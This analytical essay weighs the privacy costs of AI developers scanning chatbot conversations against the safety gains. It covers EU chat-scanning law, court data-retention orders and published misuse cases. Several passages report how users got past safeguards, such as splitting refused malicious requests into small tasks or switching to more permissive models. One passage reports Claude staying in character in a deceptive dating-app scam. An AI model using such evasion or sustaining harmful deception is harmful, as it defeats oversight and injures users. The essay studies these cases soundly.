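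For years, national governments could not agree on compulsory scanning. Denmark put mandatory scanning orders back into the draft when it took over the presidency of the Council in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material*. By November the governments had agreed on a text that dropped the orders but would make voluntary scanning permanent. Euronews (2025) reported that Breyer called the text a "Trojan Horse". Negotiations with the European Parliament began in December 2025 and were still going on in July 2026.

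### The lapse and the revival

Because the permanent law was late, the EU had already moved the temporary law's expiry from August 2024 to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two more years. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament voted to restrict scanning to suspects. Markéta Gregorová, a Pirate Party member who proposed the amendment, said scanning would also need a judge's approval. The Council wanted the extension without changes. Their talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and the regulation expired.

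Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap nevertheless carried on scanning. The ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule applied again, with no EU exception for what they were doing. Three weeks later, *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone'* (Tar, 2026) reported that lawyers said the companies were in a legal "gray area" and faced a growing risk of being taken to court.

Europol's director expressed grave concern about the effect of the lapse on investigations. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament, puts the number of reports missed at up to 55,000 a day. That is close to the daily total for the whole world. NCMEC's 950,000 reports concerning the EU in 2024 average about 2,600 a day, and at least four large companies had not stopped scanning.

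In July the Council sent the Parliament a new regulation with much the same content. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 to keep it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). But rejection at that stage needs a majority of all members, including those who do not vote, so the regulation survived. The Parliament did amend it to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages.

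The Council accepted the amendment on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the framework now runs until 3 April 2028. By then, the temporary exception will have lasted almost seven years, apart from the gap in 2026.

The other conditions in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) are nearly the same as before. Companies that were already using a scanning tool again have a grace period, this time eight months, to complete the consultation with a regulator. The Commission must report on the new law within 18 months of its entry into force.

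### What could apply to AI developers

Neither regulation covers a conversation between one person and a chatbot, so AI developers do not have to meet these conditions. Many of the conditions would still suit developers with little change.

| Condition for messaging companies | Would it transfer? | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| One stated purpose | Partly | A published list of specific harms, since developers look for many |
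| Least intrusive technology | Yes | Explaining why a milder method would not work |
| Impact assessment and consultation with a regulator | Yes | Completing both before a new classifier goes into use |
| Text tools that cannot deduce substance | No | Limiting what the classifier passes on, since it has to assess meaning |
| Objective signs of grooming | Partly | Signs based on the account's behaviour; usually no second person is present |
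| Human confirmation before a report | Yes | A reviewer checks every text-based case before the police hear of it |
| Deletion of unflagged data and a 12-month cap on the rest | Partly | Conflicts with storage meant to reveal misuse across many requests |
| Notice, complaints and access to a court | Yes | Telling penalised users where they can complain outside the company |
| Yearly figures on errors | Yes | One method of calculation for every company |
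| A duty to report every verified suspicion | No | Talk of a crime is often ambiguous in a way that a known illegal image is not |
| An exception for end-to-end encryption | No | The developer's model normally has to process readable text |
| An expiry date | Yes | Fresh approval of the monitoring every few years |

The ban on deducing the substance of messages would not work for chatbots. The model already processes the meaning of what users write, so a second program that does the same adds less intrusion than it would in a private exchange between two people. A rule for developers could instead restrict what a classifier passes on, for example by allowing a score and a category of harm but no summary of the user's life.

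Limiting the purpose of monitoring would be harder. The EU made its exception for a single kind of crime, which the law defines and almost nobody defends. AI developers search for anything their own policies prohibit, including some things that are legal, and can add to the list whenever they revise those policies. If lawmakers copied the EU's other conditions but let developers write the list, those conditions would not limit what developers could search for.

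## When automated scanning intrudes on privacy, and what harm it does

If a developer's classifier checks a message, finds nothing wrong and keeps no copy, the developer can truthfully tell the user that no person read it. Judges and philosophers disagree about whether that user has lost any privacy. If the user has lost none, the developer has little to justify until a flagged message goes to a reviewer.

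### Can a machine intrude?

Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and sorting data, since a computer is "not a sentient being". He added that the sorting protects people, because it keeps most of their messages away from human readers.

The philosopher Kevin Macnish takes a similar view in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). Suppose you leave your diary in a café and return to find it unopened on a stranger's table. You lost control of it for a while but kept your privacy, because the stranger read nothing. Macnish concludes that critics of mass collection should object to it on other grounds, such as the danger of abuse, not that it is harmless.

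In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that police do not conduct a search when a trained dog sniffs a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the dog can reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. Matching uploads against known illegal images works much the same way, but a text classifier also has to process all the lawful text.

In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court held that police cameras do not interfere with drivers' rights if they check a number plate against a list, find no match and delete the record at once. The court reversed its position in 2018, in a case from Bavaria. The judges reasoned that the police check every driver deliberately, because they cannot find the wanted cars otherwise. Each driver is therefore the subject of a police check, however quickly the computer deletes the plate.

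Philosophers who agree that scanning itself intrudes usually define privacy as a matter of control or power. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) describes it as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Andrew Roberts argues in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015) that losing privacy is bad because it gives others power over you, whether or not they use it. Both accounts explain why a user might object to a scan that nobody follows up. They are less useful for judging which scans are worse, since a spam filter also processes every email and few people feel wronged by it.

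Treating intrusion as a matter of degree avoids that difficulty. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the legal scholar Daniel Solove separates collecting information from processing it and spreading it, because each can do a different kind of harm. The European Court of Human Rights treats interception as more intrusive at each successive stage. On this view, a scan intrudes a little, and the intrusion grows with what the system keeps and what actions it can trigger.

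### One message, five systems

A man caring for his father, who has dementia and is in pain, might write to a chatbot at one in the morning that he sometimes wishes his father would die, and ask how much morphine would be dangerous. He is exhausted and afraid of getting the dose wrong.

The mildest system blocks the answer and stores nothing. For Posner and Macnish, the user has lost no privacy. Defenders of the control view would say he has lost some, but it is hard to identify any consequence of that loss. His real complaint is that the system withheld an answer he needed.

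Now suppose the system stores a score that marks his account as a possible danger to others and deletes the text. Nobody has learned anything, but other software might use the score to restrict or close his account. The view that only human knowledge matters cannot account for this, because software can make the whole decision. Deleting the text also creates a problem, since he can no longer show a reviewer what he wrote.

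A user whose messages are stored is in the position of the diary's owner, except that he cannot take the text back. The company, a future owner of the company, a thief or a court may later read it. Even if he loses his privacy only when that happens, as Macnish could argue, he can do very little about it by then. The time to protect him is therefore when the company decides whether to store the messages.

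If a flag can send a chat to a human reviewer, then on every view there is an intrusion once the reviewer starts reading. The reviewer may also open the user's earlier chats, learn about the diagnosis and the night shifts, and close the case. The user would avoid a ban, but a stranger would know how he feels about his father.

The last system can call in the police. Officers at the door would frighten his father and could start an investigation that the developer cannot stop. If software sent the report automatically, then on the human-knowledge view the intrusion would begin when an officer read it, although the important decision came earlier.

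The graded view handles these cases best, as long as we count what a system could trigger as well as what has happened so far. Developers' assurances often cover only whether people can read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that "our employees can't see it" does not mean that the company's systems can't, because scanning software has to unlock and process the text wherever it is stored.

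### What people tell chatbots

How much a stored conversation could reveal depends on what people type, which researchers have begun to measure in real conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a classifier on 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of them. About 6,500 conversations, or 3.62%, were higher risk, with details such as clinical histories, stigmatised conditions or the name of a hospital. A medical record number or similar patient identifier appeared in 632.

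People disclose most when the subject is already sensitive. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed some personal data in 35% of their conversations overall, but in more than half of those about health (51%) or mental health. They also revealed more when they treated the chatbot as a companion.

Removing names would not make such logs anonymous. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 428,865 messages, 34.5% of the total. Only 1.5% of messages stated the writer's age, and 0.3% stated the writer's gender. Users mostly revealed who they were through context, as someone would by asking for help with a shift rota at a small-town clinic.

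Software estimated the percentages, and it can misclassify a first-person riddle as a confession. The two studies of health and identity also report results for Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, which differ noticeably, so the percentages may not hold in Europe.

Automated scanning may harm the most isolated users most. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined donated chat histories and found that the most revealing conversations often contained personal and emotionally intense stories. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, more strongly among people who disclosed more. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbots made people feel worse or unhappy people sought them out.

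People would otherwise take many of these subjects to a doctor or a lawyer, who has a professional duty of confidentiality. A chatbot company has no such general duty. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and suggested an "AI privilege" to protect such conversations.

Conversations also record thoughts before people have settled on them. A chat used to draft a resignation letter may include things the writer decided not to tell the boss, such as angrier drafts, a question about suing and a paragraph about the boss's drinking. In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), the legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need room to explore ideas unobserved before they are ready to share them. Search histories raise the same concern, but chatbots also ask follow-up questions that draw out people's reasons for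 asking. Thinking aloud also makes misuse harder to detect, because a passing wish can look much like an intention.

### Self-censorship

People may hold back if they think someone could be watching, even when nobody is. Most of the evidence comes from comparing behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance became front-page news.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". Views had been rising before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Afterward they dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change.

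In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. After the 2013 Snowden leaks, searches fell for terms that raters thought might get users into trouble with the American government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

Neither study could assign surveillance at random, so other news may explain part of the decline. Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reports an experiment with about 250 people. She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone a Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment. The reminder made people less willing to speak up when they thought others disagreed with them, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified.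 She measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

By contrast, Sören Preibusch found in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) that people's use of browsers, search engines and privacy tools had hardly changed, despite months of coverage of Snowden's leaks. People may avoid a few risky subjects but otherwise carry on as usual, which would fit all four studies.

Governments can prosecute people for what they search for, so these findings may overstate the effect of monitoring by a company. There is much less research on chatbots. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, found that five participants raised worries about unauthorised access before trying the researchers' privacy tools and six did so afterwards. One feared that other users could get ChatGPT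 to reveal their details, and another mentioned a stolen password, but neither worry was about safety scanning.

Conversation logs give little sign that users become more cautious over time. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* found that personal information keeps appearing in users' later conversations. But logs don't record what people decided not to type, and users who have never heard of the reviewers have no reason to hold back because of them. If self-censorship does occur, the man with the morphine question is a likely candidate, since he has an innocent reason to ask and good reason to fear being misunderstood, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

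### Wrongful bans, prying staff and breaches

The harm from a wrongful flag is easier to document. One of the parents Google reported over medical photographs was a father in San Francisco. In 2021, Google's software flagged his pictures of his toddler's infection as child abuse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google closed his account and the police investigated. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account. The father lost years of email and photographs, as well as his phone number, because Google was also his phone company.

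This case shows that a company may keep a penalty in place and reject an appeal even after the police have cleared the person, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

Staff sometimes misuse their access to user data. In 2010 Google dismissed an engineer for breaking its privacy rules, after reports that he had looked into teenagers' accounts. Such cases are hard to count because the victim usually does not know and the employer has little reason to publicise them. There is little public evidence of how often reviewers or contractors abuse their access to chatbot conversations.

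Security failures have exposed chats. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of paying subscribers. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories.

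Safety monitoring did not cause either failure. Companies also keep chats for other reasons, above all so that users can return to them, and their websites leak information in ways unrelated to monitoring. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that several passed information such as the chat's web address to third parties. Monitoring is therefore responsible only for the harm it adds by keeping conversations the company would otherwise have deleted, creating scores, and giving more people access to conversations.

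### The sale of Character.AI

A company that keeps conversations for one purpose may later find another use for them, or sell them. On Character.AI, where people create characters and talk with them, some users chatted with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested one of the therapists, it promised that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

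Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked a Delaware court to let it sell nearly everything it owned, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The California Department of Justice reports in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that the assets included the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Also for sale were profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged for safety reasons, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

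In mid-November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a business formed the day before. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and users' consent expired when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules afterwards.

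Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character AI users' private chats, pointing to the company's privacy policy, which had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the chats, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice. Officials also appointed an ombudsman to protect consumers' privacy in the case.

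Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the service running and needed users' information so that they could still open their accounts and chats. The deal now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. In early December the sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

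The company's explanation has some merit, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations and nobody has shown that the buyer plans to misuse them. But users confided in one company under its policy, and a buyer they did not know bought their conversations. Excluding minors may also miss teenagers who gave a false age, and it does not remove what the models learned. Jones notes that models can retain personal information from their training data, so deleting the chats may not be enough. Jones wants the judge to consider ordering the models destroyed, as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has required in earlier cases.

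### The order to keep deleted chats

Even a solvent developer that wants to delete conversations can lose control of them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether users had obtained their journalism from it, perhaps to get around a paywall. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the publishers feared that evidence was disappearing.

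On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), applied even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered people with free and ordinary paid accounts and many software developers. It did not cover corporate and university customers on certain plans, or businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had stored none of those businesses' data.

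Two users tried to intervene. Belanger (2025) reports in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* that Wang turned one down because he was acting for his company without a lawyer, and rejected the other's claim that the order amounted to a mass surveillance programme. At a hearing in late May, Wang had stressed that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

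District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

The EU's Court of Justice would probably have rejected that inference as a reason to keep everyone's chats. The American order had a narrower purpose than a retention law, and it did not let police search the logs. But if someone deleted a chat about a miscarriage that summer, OpenAI kept it even though that person had no connection to the lawsuit.

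OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving the output logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored chats.

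The publishers also wanted to examine conversations from the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that they first asked for 1.4 billion. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI complied under controls meant to stop the newspaper's side from copying irrelevant material. Anthropic had already agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate case.

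Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had removed the identifying details and the court had restricted access. There is no public evidence that either order exposed a particular user. But people reveal themselves in chats mainly through context, which is hard to remove without removing the conversation too. OpenAI may have run into this problem. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the sample OpenAI handed over had so much blacked out that the court called it unusable. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its search tools. They also allege that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had assembled some 78 million anonymised conversations to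 study copyright infringement for itself.

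## What scanning every conversation adds to safety

AI developers have published some cases of spies, scammers and hackers they found among their users. Under the proportionality test, these cases justify scanning everyone only if the scanning exposed people the developer would otherwise have missed. The developer might have found the same people, with less intrusion on privacy, by following up outside tips, investigating suspicious accounts or searching a small group of users.

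### How the cases came to light

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to do gain-of-function research at a military institute on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, which can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

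Anthropic's investigators found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide what its customers wrote. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

This case is good evidence for scanning everyone, because the classifier's block was the first sign of the platform. Scanning only for dangerous biology would have been enough, but the classifier would still have had to process everyone's messages to detect which were about biology. Checks on accounts might also have worked, since the platform was hiding where its users were. Anthropic banned two other researchers, who were using Claude to work on venoms and toxins, for evading its regional restrictions. Its biological classifier had let most of their work through.

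Another investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and not with bulk scanning. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic had to examine that user's activity after the tip, but it did not need to have scanned everyone else's.

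In a third case, a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic says nobody could have seen the deception or the charges from a single exchange. Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm in a few sampled exchanges, but Claude stayed in character. Anthropic does not say what first exposed the studio. Accounts of this kind reach Claude through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic often stops them by looking for signs of account abuse.

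OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also describe how some of the company's investigations started.

| Case | What started the investigation | Did it need bulk scanning? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics (Anthropic) | A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender | Not at Anthropic; OpenAI's own method is unclear |
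| A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia (Anthropic) | "Internal detections" | Impossible to tell |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) | Investigations in the region; the sites also published near-identical articles within three minutes | Perhaps not, because the articles were public |
| A Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | A lead from WhatsApp | No |
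| A Russian campaign promoting a supposed think tank in Israel (OpenAI) | An investigation into AI-generated social media posts | Perhaps not, if the investigators started from public posts |

Anthropic describes nine influence operations. It credits outside tips for two and its own detections or investigations for the other seven. An "internal investigation" could start with a classifier's flag or with an internet address that a banned user had used before, so outsiders cannot tell from these phrases how many operations bulk scanning exposed.

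The developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Even if a classifier had first flagged every published case, the share of all cases first flagged that way could be quite different.

Conversations are useful once investigators have a suspect. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* announced bans on two clusters of accounts, probably from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, the operators had asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed details of how they ran their accounts. This is an argument for targeted monitoring, in which developers read the conversations of people already under suspicion.

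Information about an account can provide that suspicion. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts used for phishing, at least one of them registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Google's threat analysts reported in February 2026 that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning. A company can notice that volume without analysing what other users write.

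Narrower searches can also find possible misuse. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served a weapons programme. The search still exposed many harmless scientists to scrutiny, though far fewer people than a search of all users would have.

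The developers' best argument for scanning every conversation is that it can catch misuse early. A social network sees propaganda when somebody posts it, while an AI company may see the operators planning the campaign. Anthropic banned one surveillance company's account while the company's project was still a pilot. But most of the influence operations that Anthropic found had attracted little or no genuine audience, so stopping them a month earlier may not have prevented much. Early detection matters more against hackers, who in some of Anthropic's cases went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

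### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Other risk formulas multiply these factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. By adding them, the researchers could still give a high score to someone who had written working malware but had no known victim.

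| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accounts that sought help developing malware | 560 of 832 |
| Accounts that used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network | 54 of 832 |
| Average risk score of those 54 accounts | 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |
| Accounts rated medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Accounts rated medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

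Neither the number of hacking techniques an account used nor its technical skill was a good guide to how dangerous it was. A group that ran an espionage campaign in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had linked the steps together so that Claude could carry out much of the attack by itself. A developer that only counts suspicious requests could therefore rank a low-risk user above a group like this one.

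The increase in risk is less certain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and their score draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers. However, they also report that people made more requests that make sense only after a break-in.

The study cannot show what bulk scanning contributed. Anthropic found the accounts through both automated safeguards and human investigations, and the researchers do not say how many came from each. They also selected only accounts they had enough detail about. Because the sample contains only banned accounts, it leaves out hackers Anthropic missed and harmless users its classifiers flagged. A count of the accounts found only by automated scanning would be more useful than any of the risk scores.

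### Counting bans and reports

The published totals are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Such a total can include people in unsupported countries and people with stolen payment cards as well as people seeking dangerous help, so it does not measure how much harm the company prevented. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

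OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same months of 2024. Some of the increase is probably due to more users, more uploaded images and better detection. The reports are the best evidence that scanning finds a lot of serious crime, since nobody else is likely to notice an abuse image uploaded privately to a chatbot. But they are a clearer argument for image matching than for analysing everyone's text, because matching reveals almost nothing about innocent pictures.

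### A hundred million conversations

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day and one in 100,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

On these assumptions, there are 1,000 dangerous conversations a day. The classifier flags 900 of them and misses 100. It also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, or 0.1% of nearly 100 million, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When something is rare, even a small error rate among harmless cases can produce more false flags than correct ones.

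A second check can greatly reduce the number of flags that people must review. Suppose a stronger model looks at each flag in context and keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 855 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags are correct. If a person needs ten minutes for each case, the company needs about 39 reviewers working eight-hour days. Without the second check, it would need about 2,100.

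The reviewers would still read 1,000 harmless conversations every day, or 365,000 a year. The second check works this well only if it catches the first classifier's mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a violent scene from a novel. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags, reviewers would receive 10,000 harmless conversations a day, and only about one case in 13 would be real.

The result also depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

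| Dangerous conversations | Number per day | True flags left after both checks | False flags left after both checks | Share of remaining flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 85,500 | About 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | About 9 | About 1,000 | Under 1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | One every 10 days | One every 12 days | About 1,000 | Under 0.01% |

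If attempted fraud is as common as in the top row, reviewers will seldom read harmless conversations. A serious attempt to build a biological weapon might belong in the bottom row, where reviewers would read nearly 12,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Each of the two checks has the same accuracy in every row.

Someone working on a weapon would probably have more than one conversation about it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives a classifier many chances to detect the misuse. Frequent use also raises the risk of a false flag. If false positives fell at random, someone with 1,000 harmless conversations a year would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice, they depend on what people ask about, so a virologist or a security tester may trigger flags every week, while someone who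 asks for recipes never does.

Image matching has a far lower error rate than the assumed 0.1%. At the Commission's estimate of one error in 50 billion, a company checking 100 million pictures a day would wrongly flag one about every 500 days.

Text classifiers make more mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper from Anthropic, reported that a system designed to stop dangerous answers about chemistry and biology refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate it would block 50,000 of 100 million conversations, though some of those blocks would be correct. As in the example, the system runs a check that uses little compute on everything and a stronger one on whatever looks suspicious.

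Yubo's 13% for 2024 is the share of its grooming flags that were wrong, so it cannot be compared directly with the assumed 0.1%. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a developer using a single classifier could match Yubo's figure only by wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless conversation in 740,000. Yubo may have been looking for something much more common, so its result does not show that a developer could achieve an error rate this low.

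### What the scan never sees

A developer can scan only the conversations that pass through its own systems, so it can't scan those with open-weight models that people run themselves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work on Claude, but the surveillance system kept running.

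People may also use different companies' models for different parts of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. The platform behind the chikungunya application sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Scanning by one developer may therefore move some misuse elsewhere without preventing it.

Banned users come back. The operator of that platform regained access within days, and one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Hackers also steal access keys from legitimate customers so that their requests appear to come from those customers. Scanning every message has an advantage over a watchlist because a classifier can check a new account's first message. But the developer may have to work from scratch to link that message to someone it has already banned.

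Other harms are hard to detect from the text. One user in Moscow used Claude to help buy restricted goods for Russian defence customers, through price requests and supplier searches that each looked routine. Several groups deliberately split their work into harmless-looking pieces, which is why developers want to compare conversations over time. An Iranian user had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, then got further by splitting the work into smaller tasks.

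Much of an operation may not involve AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on Russian and Iranian propaganda networks. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian network had set up a research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

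Even a correct flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it properly. OpenAI banned a user's account without telling the police, and that user later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

These gaps weaken the case for scanning but don't defeat it. Many criminals prefer the strongest models, which they cannot download, and some are careless. OpenAI said in 2025 that it mostly saw people "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and slowing them down has some value. But before a developer counts a banned user as a harm prevented, it should ask what that user could do the next day with another account or model.

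### A bioweapon or a fraud

The worst outcome of misuse may be so bad that even a small chance of preventing it is a stronger reason for scanning than the number of people developers catch. Anthropic makes this argument about biological weapons. Attacks with them have been rare and have killed few people so far, but a pathogen could start a pandemic, and defences are hard to build after an attack begins. The company concludes that the expected harm from such attacks is substantial even if few people attempt one.

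Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill 10 million people and that scanning lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 100,000. Scanning would then save an average of 100 lives a year. It could go decades without catching anyone, so the lack of a publicly known success would not prove it useless.

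There is some evidence that a model without safeguards could help someone plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic describes a trial in which people had two days to write such a plan. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. All their plans still contained mistakes that would have made them fail, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. In February 2026, after accounting for its safeguards, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk of a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

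Critics can object that this reasoning would justify almost any surveillance. Even a small probability, multiplied by 10 million deaths, can outweigh the privacy of everyone who uses a chatbot, and could also outweigh that of everyone who sends a letter or buys laboratory equipment. Since people can run open-weight models at home, where developers can't monitor them, the remaining risk would seem to justify scanning their computers as well.

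The probability is also mostly guesswork. If scanning lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one in 10 million instead of one in 100,000, the expected benefit falls from 100 lives a year to one. No one can tell from published figures which of the two is closer to the truth, and the company that wants to scan usually supplies the estimate.

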